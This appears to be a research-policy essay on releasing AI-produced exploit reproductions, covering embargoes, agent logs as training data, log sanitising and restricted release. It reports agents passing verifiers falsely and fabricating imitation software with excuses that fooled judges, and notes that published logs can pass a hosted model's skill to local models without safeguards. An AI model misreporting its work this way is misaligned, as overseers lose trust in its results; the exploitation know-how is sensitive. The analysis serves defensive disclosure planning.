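On 27 June 2026, a researcher known as "bikini" published about 15 exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a collection called Exploitarium. The collection soon grew to more than 30 exploits for previously undisclosed flaws in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, PHP, the VLC media player and 7-Zip. The researcher claimed to have automated the search for bugs with OpenAI's models and tools. In an interview for *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (Poireault, 2026), the researcher confirmed that none of the maintainers had been warned.

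The researcher had used coordinated disclosure before but skipped it this time for the sake of teaching. The researcher's reasoning was that exploits for current software draw people into the field, whereas learners have to find and install outdated programs to use old ones. The installation complaint is fair, but a ready-made environment for an old flaw would solve that problem.

The most severe flaw in the collection was CVE-2026-55200, in libssh2, a library programs use to connect securely to other machines. The flaw let an attacker run code without logging in. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst at Federal Signal Corporation, told Poireault that attackers were already exploiting it. When the article appeared on 2 July, the maintainers had added a fix to their development code but had not released a version with it.

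It is hard to say how much the posted exploit contributed to those attacks, because another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the same flaw to VulnCheck, which published an advisory that attackers could also have used. The claim of active exploitation also rests on one analyst's word. The harm to the maintainers of the other projects is clearer, because they had to prepare fixes while working exploits were public. Twelve more of the flaws had received CVE identifiers by then, and the researcher who posted the exploits had invited other people to request them.

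Andrews responded by writing and publishing 44 detection rules for Microsoft's security-monitoring tools. Such direct benefits are hard to find for the research datasets. But attackers had the exploits first, and Andrews could have written the same rules from exploits shared privately a few weeks earlier. The case is good evidence that exploits help people write detection rules, but it only weakly supports giving maintainers no warning.

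### Probes within ten minutes

In the second case, a maintainer tried to handle a report quietly. Anil Madhavapeddy works on cohttp, a library for web software written in the OCaml programming language. In August 2026, he received a private report of a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor reach files outside the folder a website is supposed to serve. The person who found it had used Claude Fable.

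In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes how, before studying the patch, he asked AI models to look for problems of the same general type in the affected code. Claude Fable refused on security grounds, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent then wrote an exploit and tried it on one of his own servers, all in under a minute.

He then posted the proposed fix publicly, without drawing attention to it, so that other programmers could review it. He would normally have expected a few days of review and a release within a week or two. About ten minutes after he posted the fix, his web server began receiving requests that matched the flaw. He took this as a sign that automated systems were watching public code for security fixes, and released the corrected version on 22 August.

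The timing is striking, but Madhavapeddy inferred the link between the fix and the requests. Path traversal is one of the oldest attacks on the web, and automated scanners try it constantly. Comparing the requests with logs from the previous weeks would show whether they were new. If watchers did react to the fix, it was already public. The ten minutes are therefore a strong argument against posting a fix long before its release, but weaker evidence about embargoes that keep the fix private.

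Madhavapeddy's experiment with his own agents is better evidence against embargoes, because the fix was still private at the time. But his "rumour" was detailed, since he knew the library, the part of the code and the type of flaw. An outsider told only that some OCaml library had a problem would have had much more to search. Project Zero's early notices are in between, because they name the product but not the type of flaw. If Madhavapeddy is right, even that may now help attackers.

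### What an embargo still buys

Madhavapeddy concludes that conventional embargoes no longer give open-source projects extra time. Josh Bressers, who writes about open-source security, reaches a similar position because of the burden embargoes put on volunteers. During an embargo, a volunteer can't use the project's public code repository, automated tests or usual reviewers, and has to remember who knows about which bug. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) welcomes a decision by the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, to send low- and medium-severity reports to its public bug tracker, but admits that the benefits are still speculation.

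Red Hat, which sells and supports open-source software, defends coordinated disclosure. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that disclosure still needs a process driven by people and trust, despite the speed of AI. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in more detail. After someone finds a flaw, experts still have to confirm it, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves. That work involves several organisations, which need to trust each other with the information.

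Red Hat has a commercial interest in this, since advance notice lets it have updates ready for paying customers on the day a flaw is announced. Still, the largest case of the year supports the argument well. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, maintainers, researchers and security companies then spent two months on fixes and website protections before the announcement in October. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the episode to Kaminsky's 2008 discovery and expects many more like it, because AI tools are examining the same basic software.

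The PHP case also supports Madhavapeddy's argument, because a second company, Wiz, found the same flaws independently. Two researchers also found the libssh2 flaw independently. If well-meaning people keep finding the same bugs, criminals can find them too, and the bugs are unlikely to stay secret.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because an embargo has two uses. It keeps attackers ignorant, which AI has made much harder, and it lets defenders prepare, which is as valuable as ever. Even a day can help. In November 2026, the software-security company Semgrep used less than 24 hours' notice of a serious flaw to add protections to its product and write to its customers. Space Rogue (2026) complains in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* that another firm then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch.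 Vincent Danen of Red Hat says in CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits “Minus Seven Days”* that when attacks begin before a patch exists, an organisation depends on its other defences, and good ones give it time to patch later.

The evidence favours short embargoes with few participants for severe flaws, while minor flaws may not be worth an embargo. Keeping the group small is difficult because every company that depends on a program has a reason to ask for advance notice. In a discussion among developers of Wasmtime, a system for running programs in isolation, Chris Fallin warned that a permanent list of embargo members would tend to grow (Bytecode Alliance, 2026). According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's five-stage plan, based on the PHP case, lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. An embargo also needs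 a plan for leaks. Red Hat treats an embargo as over once information gets out, and tells the public immediately.

The debate lacks figures on how often attackers exploit embargoed flaws before the agreed date and whether this is becoming more common. Project Zero or a large vendor could probably produce them.

### Choosing the date

If the release package for an n-day contains nothing new, the embargo is already over and the team only has to decide how long after the patch to wait before publishing. Google and Anthropic now differ on this. Google's Silvanovich assumes that attackers need roughly no time to turn a patch into an exploit, while calling this an imperfect model. Anthropic still considers a 30-day wait useful.

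Each position suits some software. For a flaw as easy to exploit as Lunary's, waiting protects late patchers mainly from attackers who have no agent. Shehada and Qian's agent failed on most of its Android flaws, so a delay there withholds exploits that are hard to get elsewhere. The hardest flaws to exploit can therefore justify the longest wait, even though they may look the safest to publish.

A reasonable starting point is to wait 30 days after the fix reaches the main distributions before publishing the exploit, or 90 days if the flaw is severe or the software's users update slowly. Further delay achieves little if a working exploit of the same quality has been public for months. It also achieves little once the number of exposed systems has stopped falling, and in that case the team should consider leaving the exploit out of the release.

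A single publication date will rarely suit a package of several hundred CVEs. The team can sort them by the date of the fix and publish in batches, starting with the oldest fixes. Just before each batch, it should check that no maintainer has withdrawn a faulty patch and that no new wave of attacks has begun. Legal duties to report a flaw may impose a separate, earlier deadline. The announcement should open with the affected versions, the fixed version and any workaround, because some readers will still be running an affected version.

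## Deciding about the agent logs

A team has to decide about the log separately from the exploit. A full log nearly always contains the exploit, so the team shouldn't publish it before the exploit's release date. The log also records how the AI agent produced the exploit, which helps people who want to check the work and people who want to train another model to do the same.

### What a log adds to a finished exploit

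A finished exploit shows only what worked. The log adds the failed attempts, the agent's diagnosis of each error, the repairs that got old software running, and the order of the agent's decisions. Ullah and colleagues give the example of CVE-2024-4340, a flaw that lets an attacker crash programs that use sqlparse, a Python library for reading database queries. Given all the public information, CVE-Genie produced the 23-line exploit script in five minutes for $0.27. Given only the short CVE description, it failed to trigger the crash on the first run and succeeded on the second, and the two runs took 20 minutes and cost $4.50 in total. Someone who sees only the final script can't tell which of these happened or why the first attempt failed.

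Build repairs can save other people a lot of time. Lunary's instructions gave the wrong location for important configuration files, and set-ups kept failing until the researchers added an agent to study the project first. In another run, the set-up agent broke the environment by changing the list of folders the computer searches for programs, but a clean retry worked. These details are of little use to an attacker who only wants to break into other people's servers, but they would help an attacker's agent that practises on a private copy.

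Logs can also contain a correct diagnosis of a flaw that the agent never managed to exploit. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave small open-weight models ten flaws from CyberGym and collected 360 runs. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the model named the vulnerable function and correctly explained what was wrong. In the failed runs, the model could not turn that explanation into an input that crashed the program. Readers could not have learned this from a table of scores. It also means that the log of a failed run may spare an attacker much of the analysis.

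### Checking claims and studying errors

A verifier can pass for the wrong reason, and the log is often the best place to detect this. Ullah and colleagues tested CVE-Genie without the critic agent that reviews verifiers, using 15 CVEs that it had reproduced consistently. They counted a CVE as reproduced whenever the scripts ran and printed the hidden string. Only eight reproductions were genuine, and false reproductions rose by 47%, which is seven out of 15, so the other seven CVEs probably all passed falsely. The sample is small and the cases are easy, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere, but it is high enough that readers have good reason not to accept a passing verifier without checking it.

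In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Their system turns CVE entries into repair exercises, each with a vulnerable environment, tests and a reference fix. The system reported success on 499 of 554 CVEs, but human reviewers rejected 187 of those results. In 94 of the rejected cases, the agents had built an imitation of the software instead of the real thing. The researchers used the logs to trace most such failures to decisions early in the run. In one case, the first agent selected a single file because the project was complex, and the later agents built on that choice. Even the agent doing the final check sometimes accepted such excuses.

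Auditors can make the same mistake. An early version of Luo and colleagues' automatic judge wrongly approved 16 of 70 cases, mainly because it accepted the agents' justifications. A later version, told to ignore those justifications and classify the underlying problem, agreed with human reviewers on all 500 CVEs in the comparison. Someone auditing a log should therefore rely on the commands and their outputs, and treat the agent's commentary as unproven.

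CVE-Genie did much better with all its critics in place, and all 50 successes that the researchers checked by hand were correct. Finding no errors in 50 checks is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, or roughly 25 of the 428 successes.

In a check of 50 reported failures, 12 contained a correct exploit that the critics had rejected because the agents had not documented it well enough. If the same share holds for all 413 failures, about 100 contain working exploits, though the sample is small and the true number could be anywhere from 60 to 150. The public archive includes these runs. A team that withheld its successful logs and published the failures as harmless would therefore release working exploits without knowing which logs contained them.

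Outsiders can also learn from the genuine failures. CVE-Genie couldn't set up Discourse, an online forum program, because the project's README only links to instructions on the web, which the agents couldn't open. Readers building a similar system would know to supply the linked documentation.

### Logs as training data

Ullah and colleagues also released their logs to help others fine-tune local models (train them further on examples of a task). Open models had performed poorly in their tests. Qwen 3, for example, often described the set-up steps without carrying them out.

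Attackers can use the same examples, so publishing a hosted model's logs can pass on some of its skill to local models that lack its safeguards.

The usual way to train a model on agent logs is to have a strong "teacher" model attempt many tasks and keep the runs that a verifier accepts. Researchers then train a "student" model to predict the teacher's next action from everything before it in the log, and test the student on other tasks. A team that has reproduced several hundred CVEs already has the accepted runs, which are expensive to produce.

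A few hundred logs can be enough to train a model to do better at capture-the-flag challenges. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, had open-weight models attempt 658 of these challenges and kept 486 successful runs. Training on those runs raised the score of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, from 22.0% to 31.9% on three sets of similar challenges. CVE-Genie's 428 successes would make a similarly sized collection.

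The same researchers had already shown in *Cyber-Zero* that training doesn't require real logs. They used 6,188 public write-ups of contest solutions to simulate logs. One model played the contestant, and another, which could see the solution, made up the computer's replies. Training on 9,464 of these simulated logs raised Qwen3-32B's score to 33.4%. Withholding logs therefore does little to prevent training when detailed write-ups are public, although this method used nearly twenty times as many logs for a similar gain.

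Luo and colleagues trained the same model on about 4,000 logs of Claude Opus 4.5 repairing flaws. This raised the model's score on LiveCVEBench, their set of recent CVEs to repair, from 5.3% to 35.8%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The trained model took 58 steps on average, up from 16, and tested its fixes before submitting them. Training it instead on 4,000 logs of ordinary command-line work raised the score to 21.7%, so more than half of the improvement may have come from learning general agent skills.

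*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the project closest to exploit reproduction. Its training data include patches, questions about security, and logs of an agent writing inputs that trigger known flaws. Training raised a large Qwen 3.5 model's score on CyberGym from 29.6% to 58.1%, above the 43.3% scored by its teacher, GLM 5.2. CyberGym and the training cases both draw on ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, so any overlap between them would inflate the result. The researchers released their training cases but recommend checking who uses the finished model. That check offers limited protection if others can repeat the training.

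| Project | Training logs | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero | 9,464, simulated | Capture-the-flag challenges | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| CTF-Dojo | 486, from real runs | Capture-the-flag challenges | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| CVE-Factory | About 4,000, on repairs | Repairing recent CVEs | 5.3% | 35.8% |
| CyberFactory | Triggering inputs, patches and questions | Crashing programs with known flaws | 29.6% | 58.1% |

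Training on this scale takes a lot of computing power (CyberFactory used 256 processors), but a small team can do it. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how an independent team of seven trained three open-weight models on 164,269 verified logs, some of them from full exploits. The models improved by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results, can work better than training a model to imitate logs. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) reports that imitation only marginally improved a model's plans for penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, and that reinforcement learning improved them more. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that training on 1,000 walkthroughs more than doubled Qwen3-32B's score on one benchmark, but that the largest gains came from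 reinforcement learning with results that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs environments and verifiers, so a team that withholds only its logs may still be publishing useful training material.

Defenders can also train models on logs. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a small model, trained on recorded runs, that produces decoys to mislead AI agents attacking a website. Without the training, the model's scores fell by 3 to 6 points, and the attacking agent could still exploit three of the 15 CVEs in the test.

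### What the training results leave open

None of these results measures success in real attacks. A capture-the-flag challenge has a guaranteed solution, and about half of CTF-Dojo's improvement came from challenges for high-school students. On the hardest of the three sets, from professional contests, the model solved about two of 40 challenges before training and seven after. The CVE-Factory result is for repairing flaws. In CyberGym, a crash counts as success, and the vulnerable program is already running. A real attacker also has to find a target, get past its defences, avoid notice and usually turn the crash into something more useful.

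Open-weight models have also improved much since Ullah and colleagues judged them too weak. The best models that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested succeeded in 21 of 30 runs on a single graphics card, with no special training. One compressed to 14 gigabytes, small enough for many gaming computers, succeeded in 19. The tasks in that study were easier than CVE-Genie's, because the software was already built and a crash counted as success. Even so, researchers now need CVE-Genie's logs less to get a usable local model, and attackers have less to gain from them.

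The danger of a log therefore depends partly on which model produced it. Training on logs from o3 and o4-mini, the models behind CVE-Genie, would probably do little to improve the best open-weight models of late 2026. Logs from a current closed model that is well ahead of them could improve them much more. A team can test this by fine-tuning a current open-weight model on some of its logs and measuring how the model's performance changes on CVEs from other projects.

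### Cleaning a log before release

A log contains whatever the agent read or printed, including things that nobody meant to publish. Passwords and access keys are the most urgent problem. In the Lunary run, an agent wrote the database's login details into a configuration file. That password was harmless because it only opened a database on a disposable machine, but a real key for a cloud service can look much the same, so automatic scanners flag many harmless strings. They can also miss real keys in unusual formats. TAILOR, by He and colleagues, removes credentials before exporting a package. A team should also cancel every key it used in the experiments, so that any key the scanner missed no longer works.

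Personal data can enter a log through bug reports, sample databases and the names and email addresses that programmers leave in a project's history. Giving each person's name its own placeholder and using it throughout keeps the log readable. This may not be enough to hide the identity of someone who is quoted, because a web search for a sentence from a bug report can lead to its author.

Logs can also reproduce long passages from the advisories and bug-bounty reports that the agents read. The people who wrote them may not have agreed to their republication in a dataset. A link and the date of access can replace most of this text, but if the page changes or disappears, readers can no longer see what the agent saw.

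The hosting company's terms may also restrict training other models on the model's outputs. Zhuo and colleagues avoided OpenAI and Anthropic models in CTF-Dojo for this reason, whereas Luo and colleagues trained on logs from Claude. Permission to publish a log may not include permission to train on it. The team should read the terms that applied when it ran the experiments, ask the company about anything unclear, and state which model produced each log.

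CTF-Dojo is also a good example of careful log cleaning. To help the models solve more challenges, Zhuo and colleagues gave them public write-ups as hints, after removing the hidden strings that count as answers. They later deleted the hints from the logs, and two of them read a random 20% of the logs to check that the agent's reasoning did not repeat or paraphrase the deleted text. They did this to produce honest training data, but the method also works for preparing a public release.

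Sampling finds common problems but often misses rare ones. A 20% sample has an 80% chance of missing a password that appears in only one log. To find secrets and personal data, a team needs to search every log automatically and have someone read the flagged passages. The search should also cover any unreported bugs the agent mentions.

### Solutions that spoil a benchmark

If a model trains on the solutions to a benchmark, its score no longer measures how well it handles new problems. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to distinguish from other effects. Nearly all the models that Luo and colleagues tested did worse on CVEs published after the model's release. Their logs suggest that the models were more familiar with the older projects but had not necessarily memorised the fixes. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit after 6.4 steps on average for older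 CVEs and 10.3 for newer ones.

Publishing logs can also spoil other people's benchmarks. For example, CVE-Genie's public archive includes logs of the 79 failures on which He and colleagues tested TAILOR, and some probably contain a correct diagnosis or even a working exploit. A model trained on the archive would have an unfair advantage on that test.

Before publishing, a team should compare its CVEs with those in the main public benchmarks and withhold the logs for any that overlap, or at least list those logs. People who train models should also check their training data for overlap. Zhuo and colleagues removed three overlapping challenges from CTF-Dojo, and for Cyber-Zero they left out every write-up from the contests in their test sets.

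Matching CVE numbers won't find all the overlap between the training logs and the test, because flaws in the same program can be very similar. Lunary accounts for 35 of CVE-Genie's 428 successes. A model trained on 34 of those logs would already have learned how to install the program and where to look for the 35th flaw. Keeping all of a project's logs out of training is safer if any of its flaws are in the test.

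### Publishing less than the full log

A team that doesn't want to publish everything can redact its logs, summarise them, encrypt them or mark them so that people training models can leave them out.

| Form | What readers can still do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted log | Follow the set-up and study many of the errors | The attack appears in several places, and the editor misses one |
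| Summary of each run | Compare results, costs and types of failure | Readers have to trust whoever wrote it |
| Encrypted archive with a public password | Read everything after unlocking it | Anyone can unlock it and repost the contents |
| Marker string in every file | Read everything | Only cooperative trainers exclude the files |

Redaction takes more than deleting the final script, because exploit code can also appear in earlier logs. In CVE-Genie, the agent that plans the set-up typically recommends running a basic PoC to confirm that the software is ready. For the sqlparse flaw, the set-up agent wrote and ran one before the exploit stage began. Someone therefore has to read the set-up logs, even if only that stage is published. Heavy redaction also defeats one purpose of release, because readers can't confirm that an attack worked if they can't see it.

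A summary can give the stage each run reached, the type of error, the time, the cost and the verdict. A summary written by a model may repeat the agents' unjustified explanations for failure, as Luo and colleagues' first judge did. General advice can also improve a model's performance without logs. Yang and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 a written procedure for analysing flaws, without solutions to particular cases. Its score rose from 43.3% to 46.5%, even though each attempt had 15 minutes instead of an hour.

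Encrypting an archive and publishing the password beside it stops web crawlers from collecting the text by accident. It doesn't stop people from opening the archive, and crawlers can still collect the text if there is an unencrypted copy elsewhere. Keeping the password secret amounts to restricted access.

A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique random sequence that the team puts in every file so that people training a model can find and drop those files. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the data. But converting the files to another format can remove the marker, and a method like Cyber-Zero's could turn a marked log into new training examples without it. The research-only licence that Luo and colleagues chose also depends on people's cooperation. These measures help protect benchmarks from accidental use in training but won't stop anyone who deliberately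 trains a model for attacks.

Publishing a random sample of logs is often a better compromise. Ullah and colleagues audited 100 of 841 CVEs, which was enough for a useful estimate of how often CVE-Genie's verdicts were right. Training a model benefits much more from quantity than auditing does. In the CTF-Dojo experiments, the largest model improved almost in proportion to the number of logs, and the middle-sized one gained nothing from the first 100. A team could therefore publish about 100 complete, cleaned logs, including failures, and summaries of the rest.

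The team should choose the sample of logs by a method that outsiders can repeat, so that the team can't pick only flattering ones. If a chosen log is too dangerous to publish, an independent reviewer can check it privately, which avoids the bias of swapping it for a safer one. Publishing every log makes the most sense when the flaws are old, working exploits are already public, and the model that produced the logs is no more capable than one anyone can download.

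## Open, partial, delayed or restricted release

A team can release a reproduction package in at least six forms, and can choose a different form for each component or flaw. TAILOR's developers, for example, decide case by case what to withhold. The table lists the forms from most to least open.

| Form | What outsiders can do | What attackers still lack | Continuing work for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
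| Everything public | Check and reuse all of it | Nothing in the package | Repairs and corrections |
| Environment and verifier only | Test their own tools and exploits | The exploit | Repairs, and keeping the exploit out of every file |
| Everything after a delay | Check and reuse all of it, but later | The exploit, until the date | Watching the patches and keeping to the date |
| Access for checked users | Check and reuse all of it, if approved | A copy, unless one leaks | Judging applicants and guarding the files |
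| Results only | Compare success rates, costs and failures | Everything except the knowledge of what worked | Very little |
| Cryptographic commitment | Confirm later that the team had the files by a certain date | Nearly everything | Keeping the original files unchanged |

### Everything public

The largest planned release of this kind comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. Its rules required the finalists to publish their bug-finding systems, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper about the winning system. The organisers are also releasing the test cases and infrastructure, as Zhang, Park and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest.

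Most of the test cases are safe to publish because their flaws are artificial. The scored part of the final contained 63 flaws in code from 24 open-source repositories. The organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities, so that they could not have been in any AI model's training data. An input that triggers a planted flaw is harmless to anyone running the real program. A team that reproduces CVEs doesn't have this advantage, but a team that only needs test cases could plant its own flaws and publish everything.

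The competing systems also found 25 real vulnerabilities that were previously unknown. The contest's rules provide for openness, but the organisers' partners report each of these vulnerabilities privately to the maintainer and keep the details secret until a fix is out or 90 days have passed. Zhang and colleagues left the details out of their paper and its accompanying files. They consider the inputs that trigger these flaws especially dangerous if the contest data come out before users have the patches. The data were still awaiting official release when they wrote.

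*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven published systems remained largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because each depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists. Chin, Kim and colleagues wrote software to run such systems on ordinary machines and moved the winning system onto it. That system then found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity, in eight projects. Publication made this result possible, but only after a lot of further work.

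After a few years without maintenance, researchers may be unable to build a reproduction package's environment, while attackers can still use a short script like Lunary's on any server that nobody has updated. A team that can't promise to maintain the package therefore has a reason to withhold the exploit, even if full release looks acceptable today.

Some teams publish everything with much less planning. valmarelox's *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* links to working exploits that an AI system wrote for published CVEs in 10 to 15 minutes, for about $1 each. The article warns that defenders may lose the time they used to have before a public exploit appeared. Readers can run the code to check that the exploits work, but publishing it also takes away that time for those flaws. A few exploits for old flaws would have been enough to make the point.

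### The environment and verifier without the exploit

This form of release keeps most of the research value without giving beginners a finished exploit. When attackers have an AI agent, it protects users who patch late much better if the exploit is expensive to write, as with the Android flaws, than if it is cheap, as with Lunary.

An exploit file can remain readable after the team deletes it. Container images store changes in layers, so a file deleted in a later step can remain in an earlier layer, and code repositories keep deleted files in their history. To leave the exploit out, the team should build a fresh image from a recipe that never includes it and publish the image from a new repository. The team should also check whether the verifier reveals the exploit. A verifier that sends the malicious request contains the attack, while one that only checks that a dataset has disappeared reveals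 no more than the CVE entry does.

Malware researchers faced a similar choice, and some disabled their samples before releasing them. In 2020, the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M, a collection that includes nearly 10 million malware samples. They changed two fields at the start of each file so that Windows would not run it. Researchers can still study the code and train detectors on it, but they have to reverse the change to watch a sample run. Anyone with modest skill can do this, which the companies accepted because criminals have easier ways to obtain malware.

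EMBER, a 2018 collection covering 1.1 million files, went further and left out the files themselves. It contains measurements of each file, such as its size and the functions it calls, which are enough to train many kinds of malware detector. Nobody can turn these measurements back into working malware, but researchers also can't use them to study properties of the files that EMBER's makers didn't record.

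Exploits are harder to disable than malware because a short script with one line missing is easy to complete, especially for an AI agent that has the rest. The EMBER approach works better for exploits. A team could publish the data that a defender's tools record during an attack, with the malicious content removed.

### Everything after a delay

Delaying release makes the work less useful at first but still allows full openness later. Earlier sections covered how long to wait. The remaining problems are what the team says in the meantime and whether the release happens.

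In January 2025, the security company watchTowr analysed a severe flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that gives employees remote access to a company's network. watchTowr's *Exploitation Walkthrough and Techniques* (2025) explains how to exploit the flaw but omits the proof-of-concept exploit, which the company held back until 16 January. This delayed people who could run a script but not write one, while skilled readers could start writing their own exploit from the explanation at once. An AI agent can now do much of that work for unskilled readers, so a team that delays an exploit should usually delay the detailed walkthrough too.

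Researchers can't check a paper's claims while the package is secret, and by the time it comes out they may have moved on to newer systems. Giving reviewers private access solves part of this problem. Delayed releases also commonly never happen, because the grant has ended or the person responsible has left. Zenodo, a public archive for research files, can open a deposit automatically on a chosen date, but it will do so even if the maintainer has just withdrawn a faulty patch. Someone still has to review the deposit shortly before the date and postpone the release if necessary.

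### Access for checked users

The simplest form of restricted release is an offer to share material on request. Fang and colleagues made this offer in 2024 for the prompt that told their GPT-4 agent how to attack known flaws, after OpenAI asked them not to publish it. The prompt was probably more useful to scientists than to attackers, since readers couldn't tell how much the agent's 87% success rate depended on its wording, while anyone could write a new one. Ullah and colleagues have since published all of CVE-Genie, so withholding a prompt of that kind would achieve little now.

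Anyday Security launched the service ExploitTotal.ai in November 2026. Anyone can look up a CVE there and see whether Anyday's AI system could exploit it, but only "verified defenders" can download the PoC, which they can run in a laboratory to see whether their security products detect it. The company did not explain in its announcement how it verifies people.

The scheme may deny attackers less than it appears to. The service's home page, Anyday Security's *Exploit Total*, lists the "fastest" and "cheapest" flaws and shows which have no public proof of concept. An attacker with the same open-weight model could use those lists to decide where to spend money. Outsiders also can't check the verdicts. eSecurity Planet's *Anyday Launches Free ExploitTotal AI Tool With 200+ Reported Exploits* (2026) describes more than 200 reported working exploits, but Anyday's count may include some that are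 only crashes.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access to the model itself to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). These organisations could fix their own products before attackers had a comparable tool. In one demonstration, the model turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, which shows why Anthropic was cautious. In October, the company expanded access to versions with reduced safeguards for vetted security teams, as The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Restricted release gives a research team less control over an exploit than a company has over a model it hosts, because the company can close an account later but the team can't take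 back an exploit it has sent.

### Who checks, and against what

The research team can judge applicants for access itself, or leave the decision to a university committee, a company or an independent host. The team knows the material best but may be reluctant to admit a rival, or a critic who wants to test its claims. A company may favour its customers. A committee is more neutral but needs someone who can tell a sensible security project from one that only sounds plausible.

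An institutional email address is easy to check, but it is a poor test for the reasons of fairness discussed under the Menlo principle of justice. Better questions concern the person and the work:

- Can the applicant show who they are, through past publications, reported vulnerabilities or someone who will vouch for them?
- What will they do with the exploit, and would the environment alone be enough?
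- Where will they store it, and who else can reach that machine?
- When will they delete it, and whom will they tell if it leaks?

The team should send each applicant only the cases their project needs, so that a leak exposes fewer exploits. It also needs a published time limit for replies and a second person to hear appeals. If each application takes an hour to handle, 200 applications will take one person five working weeks.

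Few research groups can maintain restricted access for long. In 2012, Yajin Zhou and Xuxian Jiang collected more than 1,200 samples of Android malware and shared them with researchers who asked and proved their identity. Their Android Malware Genome Project stopped sharing at the end of 2015, citing limited resources and the graduation of the students involved, and later researchers could not get the original collection from its makers. A team that restricts access should arrange from the start for someone else to take over.

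### How copies leak

Vetting reduces the chance that any one recipient leaks the package, but the chances add up. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each recipient of a restricted release independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 recipients, 40% with 50 and 87% with 200. Over three years, the figure for 50 recipients rises to 78%. The 1% is invented, and real risks differ between recipients, but organisers of a scheme with many members should expect it to delay attackers rather than keep the material secret permanently.

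Microsoft shares details of coming patches with security companies that sign a confidentiality agreement, so that their products can block attacks early. In March 2012, proof-of-concept (PoC) code for a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop service appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from his report in the code. Microsoft later expelled one of the companies, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking the agreement. In 2025, after suspicions of another leak, Microsoft stopped sending PoC code to companies in countries such as China, where companies must report vulnerabilities to the government, and gave them written descriptions instead.

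Auriemma's data worked as an accidental watermark. A team can do the same deliberately by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, for example with different variable names. This may identify the source of a leak and makes recipients more careful. The method fails if two recipients compare their copies or if someone has an AI model rewrite the script.

A team can also restrict use by keeping the exploit and letting approved people send in their tools. The team then runs the attack and returns the results. Far fewer copies of the exploit exist this way, but the team has to run a computing service for as long as anyone wants to use it, and users can't examine the exploit when a result looks wrong.

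### Stores of exploits as targets

Even if every recipient is honest, a collection of several hundred working exploits is worth stealing. In the best-known theft, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained some of the US National Security Agency's tools and, in April 2017, published EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to an estimated 200,000 or more computers and disrupted hospitals across England.

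EternalBlue was an n-day exploit by the time it became public, so it is some of the clearest evidence that publishing an exploit after a patch can do serious harm. It is an extreme case because it was unusually reliable, affected a large share of the world's computers, and could spread without anyone clicking on anything. Very few flaws in a typical reproduction dataset are like this, but a team should look for the ones that are and treat them separately.

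Research groups are unlikely to protect their files better than an intelligence agency or a leading AI company. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe reaching OpenAI's internal code repositories from outside in July 2026. They proposed a code change as proof and avoided reading anything sensitive. Platforms that host research files are also targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the same month OpenAI's own models inadvertently broke into Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. The security of a dataset marked "private" on such a site depends on the site's own security.

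Deleting an exploit is safer than storing it, and the team may have little reason to keep one that would cost $3 to rebuild once the paper is finished. Any exploits the team keeps should be in an encrypted archive on a machine that it doesn't use for everyday work, with the key stored elsewhere. Access records also help, because without them the team may not know that someone has taken a copy.

### Results only

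A team can publish its success rates, costs and types of failure but withhold the package. Results can be informative without any code. *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that, in laboratory tests, a model had built five working exploit chains, each combining several flaws, across major platforms. Defenders can plan for such a capability without seeing how the chains work. But readers have to trust whoever reports the result, and they have good reason not to, since Luo and colleagues found false successes in their own system. An independent examiner can make the result more credible at modest cost by inspecting the files in private.

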